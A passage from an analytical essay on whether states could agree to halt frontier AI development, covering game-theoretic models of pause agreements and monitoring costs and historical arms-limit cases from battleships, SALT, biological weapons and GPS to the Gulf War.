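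Suppose open weights did both, reducing the leader's chance of winning from 73 to 50 per cent and *W* from 1 to 0.7. The range of *C* in which a pause and a race are both stable would widen from between 2.8 and 4.3 to between 0.8 and 5.9. A pause would then be possible at a lower *C*, but a race would be harder to escape once begun, so the outcome would depend more on whether the states trusted each other.

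These effects may be small, because the gap in this race model is the difference in states' capacity to develop superintelligence, and open weights only partly equalise that capacity. A state that downloads the best public model gets a starting point for further training and perhaps a useful research assistant, but not its rival's chips or money. Two states could therefore use the same public model in their armed forces and still have very different chances of winning a race.

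### How long an agreement could last

A state that has agreed to stop must keep deciding whether to comply, while its rival may be preparing a breakout. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how much time the state would have to respond. Fearon's war constraint describes how far two states can safely disarm, and Gan adds that an agreement that is safe at first may become unsafe later.

#### Catching up with a leader that has stopped

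The follower in this model improves through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it adds less as the gap narrows.

A hypothetical follower starts 60 points behind a halted leader and initially gains 10 points a month, 2 from its own research and 8 from diffusion. Diffusion slows as the gap shrinks, so the follower needs about 12 months to catch up, rather than the six it would need at a constant speed. After six months it is still about 19 points behind, and diffusion adds only about 2.5 points a month.

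Gan's own example has nearly the same proportions. The follower is six months behind, draws 81 per cent of its initial progress from diffusion and needs 12 months to catch a leader that halts. Gan took the lag and the catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculated the 81 per cent as the share that would make them consistent, so it is not a measurement. In a simpler version of the model, a 12-month catch-up time implies a diffusion share of 94 per cent if the lag is four months and 58 per cent if it is eight.

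In this example, the leader can stop alone for up to a year without being overtaken. Gan estimates that a 12-month pause by the leader, used for safety research, would cut the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 to 29 per cent. If both states paused, the chance would fall to 27 per cent with a 12-month pause and 7 per cent with a 24-month pause. These figures assume that the first state to complete the most dangerous period of development also removes the danger from the other state's AI. Without that assumption, the chance would still be 94 per cent after the leader's pause and 79 per cent after the 24-month mutual pause.

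#### Why the response window shrinks

If both states agree to stop improving their models, the capability gap between them stays the same, but their stocks of chips keep growing. In the example, computing power doubles every six months, so a follower that breaks the agreement after two years has 16 times the computing power it started with and reaches the leader's frozen level much sooner. The leader has less time to respond, even though its visible lead has not changed.

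Whether the agreement survives depends on the cost of monitoring. In Gan's example, each state gets 2.5 from cooperation before it pays for inspections. A state that breaks out successfully gets 3.2. If the other state detects the breakout in time, it resumes training, and each gets 1 from the resulting race. A 32 per cent chance of being caught in time is just enough to deter cheating, because it lowers the cheater's expected payoff to about 2.5, the same as from cooperation.

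As the window shrinks, inspectors need to have the same 32 per cent chance of success in less time, which costs more.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of sufficient monitoring | Payoff from cooperation after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Since a race is worth 1, both states prefer the agreement at month 18 but not at month 24. They can support it until month 18.9, when the follower would need 6.9 months to catch up.

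If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until at least month 31.8, close to the end of the planned 36-month pause. If it cost twice as much, the states would never sign. A leader that needs two months to restart its own training can support the agreement only until month 10.9. If both states must also do the same amount of safety research, the agreement becomes more valuable to them and lasts until month 25.5.

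The clock depends on growth in computing power, so a treaty that froze each side's stock of chips would stop it. The MIRI draft's limits on research into better AI chips would slow it.

#### Similar rivals have less time

A follower that relies on its own research catches up faster, because its progress does not slow as the gap closes. If it has as much computing power as the leader but is six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either state would pay for at the original price, though they could sign an agreement at half that price.

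Two states that both stopped at the public baseline, with no better models in reserve, would have no gap to close. Either could get ahead at once by cheating, so an agreement between them depends on how large a lead the cheater would need to do serious harm. Gan measures this lead by how long a full-speed program would take to build it at the start of the pause. If a six-month lead is enough, an agreement at the original price is impossible. If it takes 12 months, the agreement can last until month 12.4, and if it takes 18 months, until month 22.8. Open weights could therefore make an agreement harder to keep by making rivals more alike, unless a small lead over the public baseline is of little use.

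#### How far to trust the dates

The figure of 18.9 months does not indicate how long a real treaty would last. Gan calls the calibration illustrative and chose the payoffs and monitoring costs without evidence of what governments would accept, and the result depends heavily on how dangerous a race is assumed to be. When Gan uses the scenario's own 80 per cent chance that a race ends in catastrophe, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart such a dangerous race, so its threat to respond is not credible. If the chance of catastrophe is only 28 per cent, cooperation is worth less, and the agreement cannot be sustained beyond month 0.1.

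Another assumption in the example is that being overtaken at the frozen level is a serious defeat. Yet even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the leader still reaches the most advanced stage of AI first, after 39.6 months. A breakout matters in this case only if the follower can use its temporary lead before then.

Experts also disagree about how difficult monitoring would be. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to recognise because it would need enormous data centres. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are less hopeful. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from the RAND Corporation and Perry World House, they argue that civilian and military AI are often so alike that inspectors would have to pry into a state's military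 and economic secrets. Gan's monitoring cost leaves out the security risk of exposing such secrets, so it could be too low.

### The claim that a small lead could decide everything

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the rest of the world. Bostrom discussed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the holder could keep its position indefinitely. If a lead of a few months could grow into such an advantage, a state could not safely tolerate any gap.

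*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects the arguments of people who expect a small lead in AI to become decisive. They believe that AI will eventually do most AI research, so the state with the best AI will also improve its AI fastest. A small early lead would then grow until nobody could close it. The leader could use its AI to develop new weapons, missile defences that stop a nuclear attack, or cyberattacks that disable a rival's nuclear forces. The paper quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive.

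A constant lag can become more dangerous when progress speeds up. Suppose a follower is always three months behind. If capability doubles every six months, the leader has about 1.4 times the follower's capability. If automated research makes capability double every month, the leader has eight times as much. The follower still reaches the leader's present level three months later, so the lead is decisive only if the leader can do something irreversible in those three months.

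Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first state to build AGI could completely dominate the others. If it couldn't, they argue, losing a race would be much less frightening, because the other nations could resist the winner together and might catch up in time. Katzke and Futerman argue that AI would give a state a decisive military advantage only if it defeated nuclear deterrence and improved military capability very suddenly. Rivals could keep up with gradual progress, or interfere once they saw where it was leading.

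James Fearon disputes the second condition in his essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that even AGI could not provide a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power or a perfect defence against retaliation. Nobody could realistically test such a complicated attack in advance. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect critical computers from networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. Even a state with a huge advantage in AI and conventional forces therefore could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

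Spying may also shorten a lead. Katzke and Futerman point out that even the Manhattan Project leaked important information to the Soviet Union. They describe a dilemma for the leader, whose rivals can keep up if they can steal its work and have more reason to attack if they can't.

Fearon's argument is the strongest of these replies because it does not depend on how fast AI improves. But it applies only to states with nuclear forces that can survive an attack, and it concerns what AI could really do, while governments act on what they believe. In the same collection, Karl Mueller warns that leaders might attack a rival because they expect it to gain the ability to disarm them, even if it never could. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states may reach different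 conclusions about who is ahead. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that a government that feared for its country's survival might even accept a risk of nuclear war to stop a rival.

Such beliefs make stopping alone look reckless and make it more valuable to stop a rival by agreement, but they also raise the reward for cheating. Suppose a successful breakout in Gan's example were worth 6.4 instead of 3.2, with the other payoffs unchanged. Inspectors would then need a 72 per cent chance of catching it in time. Even at the start of the pause, inspection at that level would cost about 2.9, almost twice what each state gains from cooperating.

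A halt could also prolong a dangerous period of uncertainty. Sarah Kreps argues in her essay that the danger is greatest before AGI arrives, while states do not know what their rivals can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed leads companies and governments to neglect safety. Inspections would reduce the uncertainty that worries Kreps, so her argument is stronger against an unverifiable halt than against a well-monitored one.

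### What the leader, the follower and a third state want

The leader gives up the most by stopping, because it has the best chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on secure AI chips, offer a simple way to estimate whether it would still join an agreement to stop. They assign a value of 1 to an agreement and 0 to both losing the race and suffering a catastrophe. The value of racing is then the value of victory multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe and by the chance of winning.

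If the agreement is worth 1 to each state, victory is worth 1.5, defeat and catastrophe are worth 0, and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, a state prefers the agreement unless its chance of winning is above 74 per cent. A leader with an 80 per cent chance expects 1.08 from racing, so it narrowly refuses. The leader would accept if the chance of catastrophe were above about 17 per cent, or if the follower offered concessions worth 0.08. The follower, with a 20 per cent chance of winning, expects only 0.27 from racing, so it has a strong reason to offer them. If victory were worth 2, the leader would expect 1.44 from racing and require much larger concessions.

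A large lead makes the leader less willing to stop in Aarne and Petrie's calculation but more willing in the model by Roussel and colleagues. Aarne and Petrie treat the agreement as a lasting balance of power, while Roussel and colleagues assume a pause for safety, after which the leader can still win. A confident leader may therefore accept a temporary pause that protects its lead but reject a permanent halt. A less confident leader has more reason to accept either. Rendall and colleagues stress that a race can have at most one winner and that nothing guarantees it will be the United States.

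For the follower, a halt prevents the leader from getting further ahead but may make the follower's inferior position permanent. In Gan's main example, each state would get half of the control over the future in a contested race, and cooperation preserves these shares. If the leader would get 60 per cent instead, the follower gains less by cooperating and more by cheating, and the last date on which both can support the agreement moves from month 18.9 to month 2.9. A follower is therefore more likely to comply with an agreement that gives it more than its present share. The MIRI draft's permission to keep using closed models would make the follower less likely to comply.

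In Aarne and Petrie's terms, a third state that cannot train frontier models has no chance of winning a race, so the race is worth nothing to it and any agreement that preserves its independence is better. It also shares the danger if another state loses control of its AI. If it has no nuclear weapons, then by Fearon's argument it has little protection from a state with a decisive lead, so a halt is worth even more to it.

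The third state would lose the better public models that continued competition might have produced. That loss would matter little if existing models met its needs, and its rivals would not get better ones either. It might object more if it expected to benefit from advances made elsewhere. When *W* is low, even the losers of a race gain a good deal from superintelligence, as long as nobody loses control of it.

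A third state with enough chips to train its own models might want the United States and China to keep to a halt but prefer not to join it. The two leading states would then have to offer it something for joining or penalize it for staying out.

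## Historical cases: arms limits judged by ratio and by sufficiency

Governments have had to decide whether to keep improving a weapon when they already had enough of it. The main naval powers limited their battleships by ratio in 1922. From 1969, the United States tried to judge its nuclear forces by sufficiency, and it gave up biological weapons because other weapons could serve the same purpose. In 2000, it opened accurate satellite navigation to everyone. These decisions offer some evidence on whether a state that cares about its lead will refuse to stop improving its weapons.

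### Battleships: a limit by ratio

HMS Dreadnought, which joined the British fleet in 1906, was faster than other battleships and carried ten heavy guns when most had four. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, it made all other battleships obsolete. This was a problem for Britain, which owned more of the obsolete ships than any other country. The National Interest's *HMS Dreadnought Made All Other Battleships Obsolete* puts the British lead at 25 first-class battleships when Dreadnought entered service, but at only one ship in the new class.

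The older ships could still bombard forts as well as before, and in 1915 Britain and France sent many of them to attack Turkish forts at the Dardanelles. But the ships could no longer fight the best enemy ships, so Britain had lost relative advantage.

Critics accused Admiral John Fisher, the head of the navy, of throwing away Britain's advantage. But other navies were planning similar ships, so the old lead would probably have disappeared anyway. Navy General Board describes how historians later doubted that Fisher had intended a "dreadnought revolution". Britain still had to start again from near equality, and it outbuilt Germany in the race that followed, but at great expense.

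#### The Washington Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan began another building race. They ended it in February 1922 with the Washington Naval Treaty, which France and Italy also signed. The five powers abandoned most of their building programmes and accepted limits on capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers).

| Country | Limit on capital ships (tons) | Share of the American limit |
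|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% |
| Britain | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% |

Japan had good reasons to accept a smaller fleet even if it cared only about relative strength. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō recognised that limiting Japan's fleet would also make the American fleet smaller and less threatening. Yamamoto Isoroku, who later commanded the Japanese fleet, thought Japan could not win a building race against American industry. The encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty* quotes his view that the ratio suited Japan because it was "a treaty to restrict the other parties". Both men reasoned like the follower in the earlier illustration, who accepts a limit because of what its rival gives up.

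The United States could have afforded the world's largest fleet more easily than any other country, but it gave up the chance to have one. Congress had become reluctant to pay for the ships, however, so the American negotiators may have traded away some that would never have entered service.

Bargaining by ratio also made the fleets larger than they needed to be. Japan wanted to keep Mutsu, a new battleship that the first American proposal would have scrapped. Under the compromise described in Naval Gazing (2018), Japan kept Mutsu and scrapped an older ship. In return, its rivals got four more modern ships, as the United States completed two battleships that were over 90 per cent finished and Britain could build two new ones.

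Competition continued in ships that the treaty limited less tightly. The treaty restricted the size and guns of cruisers but not their number, so the navies built many of the largest cruisers allowed. Each signatory could also convert two existing capital-ship hulls into aircraft carriers, which proved more important than battleships in the next war.

#### Why Japan left

Many Japanese officers never accepted 60 per cent. They planned to wear down an American fleet as it crossed the Pacific and then defeat it near Japan, and they calculated that this required 70 per cent of American strength. With 60 per cent, Japan would have to sink two fifths of the American fleet before it could meet the rest on equal terms, compared with three tenths if it had 70 per cent. The difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed. Katō accepted the lower figure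 partly because the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen their bases on many Pacific islands, which made it harder for them to fight near Japan.

The 1930 *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (text at NavWeaps), agreed at London, barred the powers from starting replacement capital ships until 1937. It also extended the limits to cruisers and other warships. Opponents of the treaty in Japan accused their government of overruling the navy, and an ultranationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi that November. The army's seizure of Manchuria in 1931 then worsened Japan's relations with the United States. In 1934, Japan demanded equal limits, and the other powers refused. Japan gave the required two years' notice that December, and the Washington limits expired at the end of 1936.

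Japanese planners hoped to overcome American numbers with better ships. They designed the giant Yamato class assuming that the United States would not build battleships too wide for the Panama Canal. But Yamamoto had been right about American industry. In 1940, Congress voted to expand the fleet by about 70 per cent, an increase Japan could not match.

Japan therefore both accepted and rejected the ratio for relative reasons. Katō compared 60 per cent with the ratio Japan would have after an unlimited arms race, while his opponents compared it with the ratio they thought Japan needed to win a war. Pride also played a part, since many Japanese resented a treaty that ranked their country below the United States and Britain.

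Battleships were easier to limit than AI models are. They took years to build in large shipyards, and their tonnage was a fair guide to their strength. Inspectors cannot judge how good a model is from the size of a data centre, and anyone with access to a finished model can copy it in hours. Navies also had no public baseline like today's open-weight models, which any country can download for free. The National Interest notes that even Brazil had ships more powerful than Dreadnought by 1910, but Brazil had to buy them from British shipyards.

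### Nuclear missiles: a sufficiency doctrine and the demand for equality

A week after Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, a reporter asked him what nuclear superiority meant when each side could already destroy the other. In *The President's News Conference*, Nixon (1969) replied that superiority might drive the weaker side to build more weapons, and that parity did not guarantee peace because wars usually occur when both sides think they can win. He preferred the word "sufficiency", which his adviser Henry Kissinger had suggested.

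The word "sufficiency" was also politically useful. Arms control expert Michael Krepon explains in *Sufficiency* (Arms Control Wonk, 2013) that the Soviet Union would not accept American superiority in the coming arms talks, but American sceptics would protest if Nixon openly abandoned it. When asked what sufficiency meant, Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard said it was "a good word to use in a speech" and otherwise meant nothing.

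#### What counted as enough

Nixon did give the word an official meaning. The National Security Council's *Criteria for Strategic Sufficiency* (1969) contains four requirements, which he approved that June:

1. American forces must be able to survive a surprise attack and retaliate strongly enough to deter it.
2. The Soviet Union must have no incentive to strike first in a crisis.
3. The Soviet Union must not be able to cause significantly more deaths and industrial damage in the United States than it would suffer itself.
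4. American defences must keep the damage from small attacks or accidental launches low.

The third requirement is relative. Suppose each side could kill 60 million of the other's people, and the Soviet Union then built shelters that would save half of its own. The United States could still do terrible damage in retaliation, perhaps enough to deter any attack, but it would no longer meet the third requirement. The first requirement also depends partly on the rival, because the United States would need more missiles, or better-protected ones, if Soviet missiles became more accurate.

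A later government review, the *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169* (Office of the Historian), found that these criteria were the only formal presidential guidance on nuclear policy apart from the instructions for the arms talks. Packard's joke was unfair in one respect, because officials had no other guidance for planning.

In a foreign policy report from the early 1970s, *The Doctrine of Strategic Sufficiency*, Nixon gave "sufficiency" a military and a political meaning. Militarily, the United States needed enough force to deter an attack. Politically, it needed enough to prevent anyone from coercing it or its allies, so other governments' impressions of the balance also mattered. Nixon wrote that small numerical advantages had little military relevance, and he thought it pointless to seek large ones because the other side would almost certainly spend whatever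 it took to restore the balance. But he warned that the United States would respond to Soviet improvements that threatened to upset that balance. His version of sufficiency therefore didn't require a lead, but it still limited how far the United States could fall behind.

#### SALT I

In May 1972, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced a treaty limiting missile defences and a five-year Interim Agreement limiting offensive missiles. An Aerospace Corporation account (2021) describes the Interim Agreement as a holding action while the two sides negotiated something better.

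According to the text in NTI's *SALT I*, neither side could start building new fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. The United States could have up to 710 missile launchers on submarines and the Soviet Union up to 950. Both could modernise their missiles. The agreement did not limit long-range bombers or the number of warheads on each missile, which helps explain why American negotiators accepted fewer launchers.

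| Measure in 1972 | Side ahead |
|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | Soviet Union |
| Permitted missile launchers on submarines | Soviet Union |
| Weight that the missiles could carry (throw-weight) | Soviet Union |
| Long-range bombers | United States |
| Nuclear warheads on long-range forces | United States |
| Bases near the rival's territory | United States |

Each side could find a measure by which it had lost. The Soviet delegation complained that the submarine limits only partly made up for the United States' bases abroad and its allies' own missile submarines. The American delegation rejected this argument.

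*Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972) defended the agreement by comparing it with what would have happened without it. The United States had no plans to build more land-based launchers, while the Soviet Union was still building missiles and could produce eight or nine submarines a year. On this argument, the freeze kept the Soviet lead in launchers from growing and required the United States to give up little. Katō had made much the same comparison at Washington.

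#### The Jackson amendment

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who distrusted the Soviet Union, objected to the Interim Agreement's unequal limits. His amendment asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not leave American intercontinental forces "inferior to the limits provided for the Soviet Union" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, *The Jackson Amendment*, 2009). The Senate passed the amendment 56 to 35 in September 1972 (Voteview, *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824*). Congress approved the agreement later that month (U.S. Congress, 1972).

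Few senators wanted to vote for inferiority, but equality was hard to define. At different times in the debate, Jackson spoke of equal numbers of launchers, launchers adjusted for throw-weight, and a balance that included bombers. A negotiator could meet one of these standards and still fail another. Krepon writes that Jackson worried about Soviet land-based missiles far more than he valued American advantages in submarines and bombers.

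The amendment made it harder to trade one kind of advantage for another. In *The Detente Dilemma*, an extract from his memoirs in TIME magazine, Kissinger (1982) recalled trying to make such a trade with the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev in March 1974. The Soviet Union would have kept more missiles and bombers in total, while the United States would have had more missiles with several separately aimed warheads (MIRVs). Brezhnev proposed 1,100 of these missiles for the United States and 1,000 for the Soviet Union. Kissinger wanted a wider gap, but Brezhnev said he would be "destroyed" if he agreed. Leaders on both sides evidently had to worry about how the numbers would look at home.

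At Vladivostok that November, the two governments settled instead on equal ceilings, which became the basis of SALT II, the treaty they signed in 1979. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* gives the ceilings as 2,400 missile launchers and bombers on each side, of which 1,320 could be missiles with MIRVs. The common ceiling was high enough to require few cuts, and critics led by Jackson attacked it within weeks, according to NZPA-Reuter, even though they had demanded equality. The United States never ratified SALT II, but both sides said they would respect its limits, and the United States did so until 1986.

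#### Kissinger's question

Kissinger had lost patience with this argument at the Moscow summit in summer 1974. "What in the name of God is strategic superiority?" he asked reporters, and said he did not see what anyone could do with it at such high numbers. Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Henry Kissinger’s Mixed Record on Nuclear Arms Control*, reads the outburst as Kissinger's attempt to defend his negotiations from Jackson and his allies. *The Strategic Balance Between Hope and Skepticism*, an article from the period, used the quotation to represent one side of the debate in Washington.

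The conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly answered that superiority had protected the United States and its allies from 1945 to 1968. Kissinger later put the remark down to fatigue and exasperation. When he testified to the U.S. Senate on SALT II in 1979, he gave an answer similar to Schlafly's, saying that American nuclear superiority had for decades made up for the Soviet advantage in ground forces near Europe. He thought the Soviet Union was unlikely ever to launch a nuclear first strike, but that it might take more risks in regional conflicts now that American superiority was gone. He also criticised the doctrine of the 1960s for judging American forces by the damage they could do, whatever the size of the Soviet forces.

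Kissinger pointed to the Soviet response after the United States stopped adding launchers in 1967, when it had 1,054 land-based missiles and 656 on submarines. The Soviet Union caught up by mid-1970 and, contrary to what the Johnson administration had expected, kept building until the 1972 agreement froze its numbers. This is weaker evidence against unilateral restraint than it looks, because the United States had stopped only in launchers. It was developing MIRVs, which let each missile hit several targets, and its number of warheads rose quickly in the 1970s.

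Kissinger's two positions conflict less than they seem to. In 1974 he asked what superiority could do in a war that would destroy both sides, and in 1979 he explained what it could do for allies and in crises short of such a war. A force can be sufficient to deter an attack on its owner but not to protect a distant ally. Whether superiority helps in crises is a separate question, which scholars have studied statistically.

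The comparison with AI is weakest on deterrence. A few surviving submarines could destroy a country however many missiles it had, so a nuclear power could fall behind in numbers and still be safe. AI offers no obvious equivalent, because a state with a weaker model cannot count on it to keep a stronger one out of its networks. But AI would not replace nuclear weapons, so a state that has them could still rely on them to deter the worst attacks.

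SALT I better illustrates how competition shifts under a limit. The two sides could use satellites to count launchers but not the warheads inside missiles, so they limited launchers and added warheads. A treaty that limited only the computation used to train AI would leave a similar gap, which the research restrictions in the MIRI draft are meant to close.

### Biological weapons: when other weapons were enough

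On 25 November 1969, five months after he approved the nuclear criteria, Nixon announced that the United States would give up all biological weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did. It would destroy its stocks and limit research to defensive work such as vaccines. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, which are poisons that living things produce.

Nixon said publicly that biological weapons had unpredictable and possibly uncontrollable effects. William Safire, one of his speechwriters, recalled him giving a simpler reason in private, which was that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. If so, biological weapons added nothing essential to deterrence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff still wanted to keep the ability to retaliate in kind, but Defense Secretary Melvin Laird supported ending the programme.

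In the 1960s, American tests over the Pacific had shown that aircraft could spread biological agents over very large areas. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, saw this as a reason to stop developing such weapons, because if the United States perfected a cheap weapon of mass destruction, poorer countries could copy it and threaten the United States, which already had nuclear weapons and powerful conventional forces. Even a government that cared only about its military lead could support renouncing biological weapons, since this would help keep weapons of mass destruction expensive.

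This argument has some force for AI if frontier advances soon reach the public. A leader that trains a model able to design new weapons may benefit for a few months, but once someone publishes an equally capable model, weaker states and terrorist groups may benefit for years. The leader's gain from going first then depends on whether it can prepare defences before then.

#### The Soviet programme

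The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and it came into force in 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspection system. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. It set up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that developed weapons alongside real medical products, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but did not learn the scale of the programme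 until Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

The end of the American biological weapons program did not reassure the Soviet government. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that his colleagues thought the Americans were lying and had continued the program in secret. Without inspections, the United States could not convincingly prove that it had stopped.

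As far as anyone knows, the Soviet Union never turned this secret lead into a military or diplomatic victory. That fits Nixon's belief that nuclear weapons were a sufficient deterrent, but it is weak evidence, because the two sides never fought the kind of war in which the secret weapons might have mattered. Weapons also cannot intimidate a rival that does not know about them. The case gives stronger evidence about verification, since a large breakout went mostly undetected for well over a decade.

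Biological weapons differ from AI mainly in that they did only one job, which nuclear weapons could also do. AI does many jobs, from translating documents to finding software flaws, and no single weapon could replace it in all of them. In both fields, civilian work is hard to tell from military work, since a vaccine factory, for example, can also produce weapons, but large data centres are easier to find than germ laboratories.

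### GPS: accurate navigation for everyone

The Global Positioning System (GPS) comes closest to a public baseline. Its satellites broadcast the time, and a receiver calculates its position from the differences in when the signals arrive. The American armed forces built the system for themselves but also provided a civilian signal. Until 2000, they added errors to this signal that could put civilian positions off by about 100 metres. Military receivers used secret codes to remove the errors.

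Bill Clinton ended this practice, known as selective availability, on 1 May 2000, and civilian receivers immediately became up to ten times as accurate. Cutting the error from 100 metres to 10 shrinks the area where an object might be by a factor of 100, which greatly helps both drivers and people guiding missiles.

Selective availability had already lost much of its military value. Ground stations could measure the errors and broadcast corrections, and the US Coast Guard ran a network of them. During the 1991 Gulf War, the US armed forces had so few military receivers that they bought civilian ones and switched off the errors so that their soldiers could navigate. Clinton said that ending the errors would have little effect on national security and that the United States could now deny GPS to an enemy in a particular region.

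#### A different kind of lead

The United States kept improving military navigation. In 2005 it launched the first satellite with M-code, a new encrypted military signal that is harder to jam or imitate. M-code sits apart from the civilian signals in the radio spectrum, so American forces can jam the civilian signals in a war zone and still use their own. But the programme to supply M-code receivers ran years behind the satellites, and the signal gave troops little advantage until the receivers arrived.

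In 2007, the United States announced that its next generation of satellites would not be able to add errors to the civilian signal. It kept the option of denying the signal locally. When the European Union planned a signal for its own system, Galileo, that would have overlapped with M-code, American officials objected that they could not jam the Galileo signal without disrupting M-code. The two sides agreed on a different arrangement in 2004.

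Other powers did not want to depend on GPS, which the United States could deny them. Russia restored its GLONASS system, China completed a global version of BeiDou in 2020, and the European Union went ahead with Galileo. The civilian GPS signal was accurate enough for most of their needs, but they could not be sure of having it in a war.

GPS is mixed evidence for the four-premise argument. The American armed forces accepted that everyone would have a baseline level of accuracy and then looked for an advantage elsewhere, which supports the claim that militaries want a lead even when a public technology meets many of their needs. But much of that lead came from protecting their own signals and jamming others'. If the same is true of AI, an army could gain an advantage over a rival with the same public model by defending its own data centres, securing its data and disrupting the rival's communications.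 This weakens the premise that only frontier training can give a lead.

The United States still controls GPS because it owns the satellites and can jam the signal, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot take back weights that people have downloaded. In this respect GPS is more like a closed model that a company offers over the internet. The governments that built their own navigation systems may have less reason to build their own AI models if they can keep a copy of a good public one, although they would still need the chips to run it.

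Accuracy also matters less after a certain point. A bomb that lands within 3 metres of a building destroys it about as well as one that lands within 1 metre. Further improvement in AI may likewise matter little in some tasks, such as translation, but nobody knows whether it reaches that point in finding software flaws or designing weapons. The decision of 2000 would have been much harder if each gain in accuracy had helped the United States to develop the next one.

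### What four cases can establish

The cases are most useful for refuting claims about what states never do, because one counterexample is enough, even an unusual one. The Washington Treaty shows that a state concerned with its rank can accept a limit, and the American renunciation of biological weapons shows that a state can give up a type of weapon while its rival keeps it.

These four cases cannot show how often states accept such limits, because they were chosen to illustrate the difference between ratio and sufficiency and leave out the many weapons that governments never seriously tried to limit. The United States was also involved in all four. It may have found restraint easier than a weaker or more exposed country would, because two oceans separated it from its main rivals and it had nuclear weapons from 1945.

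It is also hard to say how much the valuation mattered in each case. Japan decided to leave the naval treaties at a time of war in China and political violence at home. Nixon wanted agreements with the Soviet Union while an expensive war in Vietnam made Congress reluctant to pay for new weapons. A government with the same view of relative advantage might have chosen differently in a calmer period or with more money.

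In all four cases, the states that accepted limits kept other ways to compete. The naval powers built cruisers and carriers, and the nuclear powers added warheads. The United States kept its nuclear weapons when it gave up biological weapons, and kept its military signals when it opened GPS. None of these states gave up a technology that might improve almost every other weapon. A halt to frontier training would be partly similar, in that states could still adapt public models and improve their other forces. But if frontier AI would soon transform those forces too, a government could not rely on them to make up for the AI it had given up.

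## Studies of past wars and crises: whether better technology wins

The claim that a state's security depends on its lead assumes that better technology helps win wars or settle disputes. Researchers have tested this assumption on battles, where armies used their weapons, and on nuclear crises, where governments only threatened to use them. None of these cases involved modern AI, but several studies show how much a better weapon helped armies that fought well and armies that fought badly, which matters for any technology that rivals can share.

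### The Gulf War: better weapons and Iraqi mistakes

In 1991, a coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait and lost 240 of its 795,000 troops. Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, tried to explain this loss rate, which was less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967. The best published forecast of the coalition's losses had been wrong by a factor of three.

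Stephen Biddle, an American military analyst, found facts that did not fit most people's explanation, the coalition's advanced technology. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and at least 600 of them probably fought back. The US Marines attacked mainly in tanks from the 1960s, without thermal sights or the newest armour, and lost fewer tanks than the US Army did. In exercises in the Mojave Desert, American units with the most modern tanks almost always lost to a highly trained opposing force that simulated the T-72, Iraq's best tank.

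Poor Iraqi skill alone does not explain the outcome either, because earlier armies had probably fought just as badly and still inflicted far heavier losses. Biddle argued that technology and skill had multiplied each other's effects. Iraqi troops piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground, and American thermal sights could find the exposed tanks even in a sandstorm. Iraqi observation posts also failed to warn of the ground attack. After weeks of bombing, tank crews had learned to shelter away from their vehicles, so the attackers probably found many tanks empty.

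Biddle tested this idea with computer simulations of one battle, 73 Easting, in which American cavalry destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles and lost one of their own to Iraqi fire. The simulations changed the American technology and corrected some of the Iraqi mistakes.

| American technology | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal sights and control of the air | Poor positions and no warning | 2 |
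| Thermal sights and control of the air | No warning | 5 |
| Thermal sights and control of the air | Poor positions | About 2 |
| Thermal sights and control of the air | Neither | Almost 50 |
| Control of the air only | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
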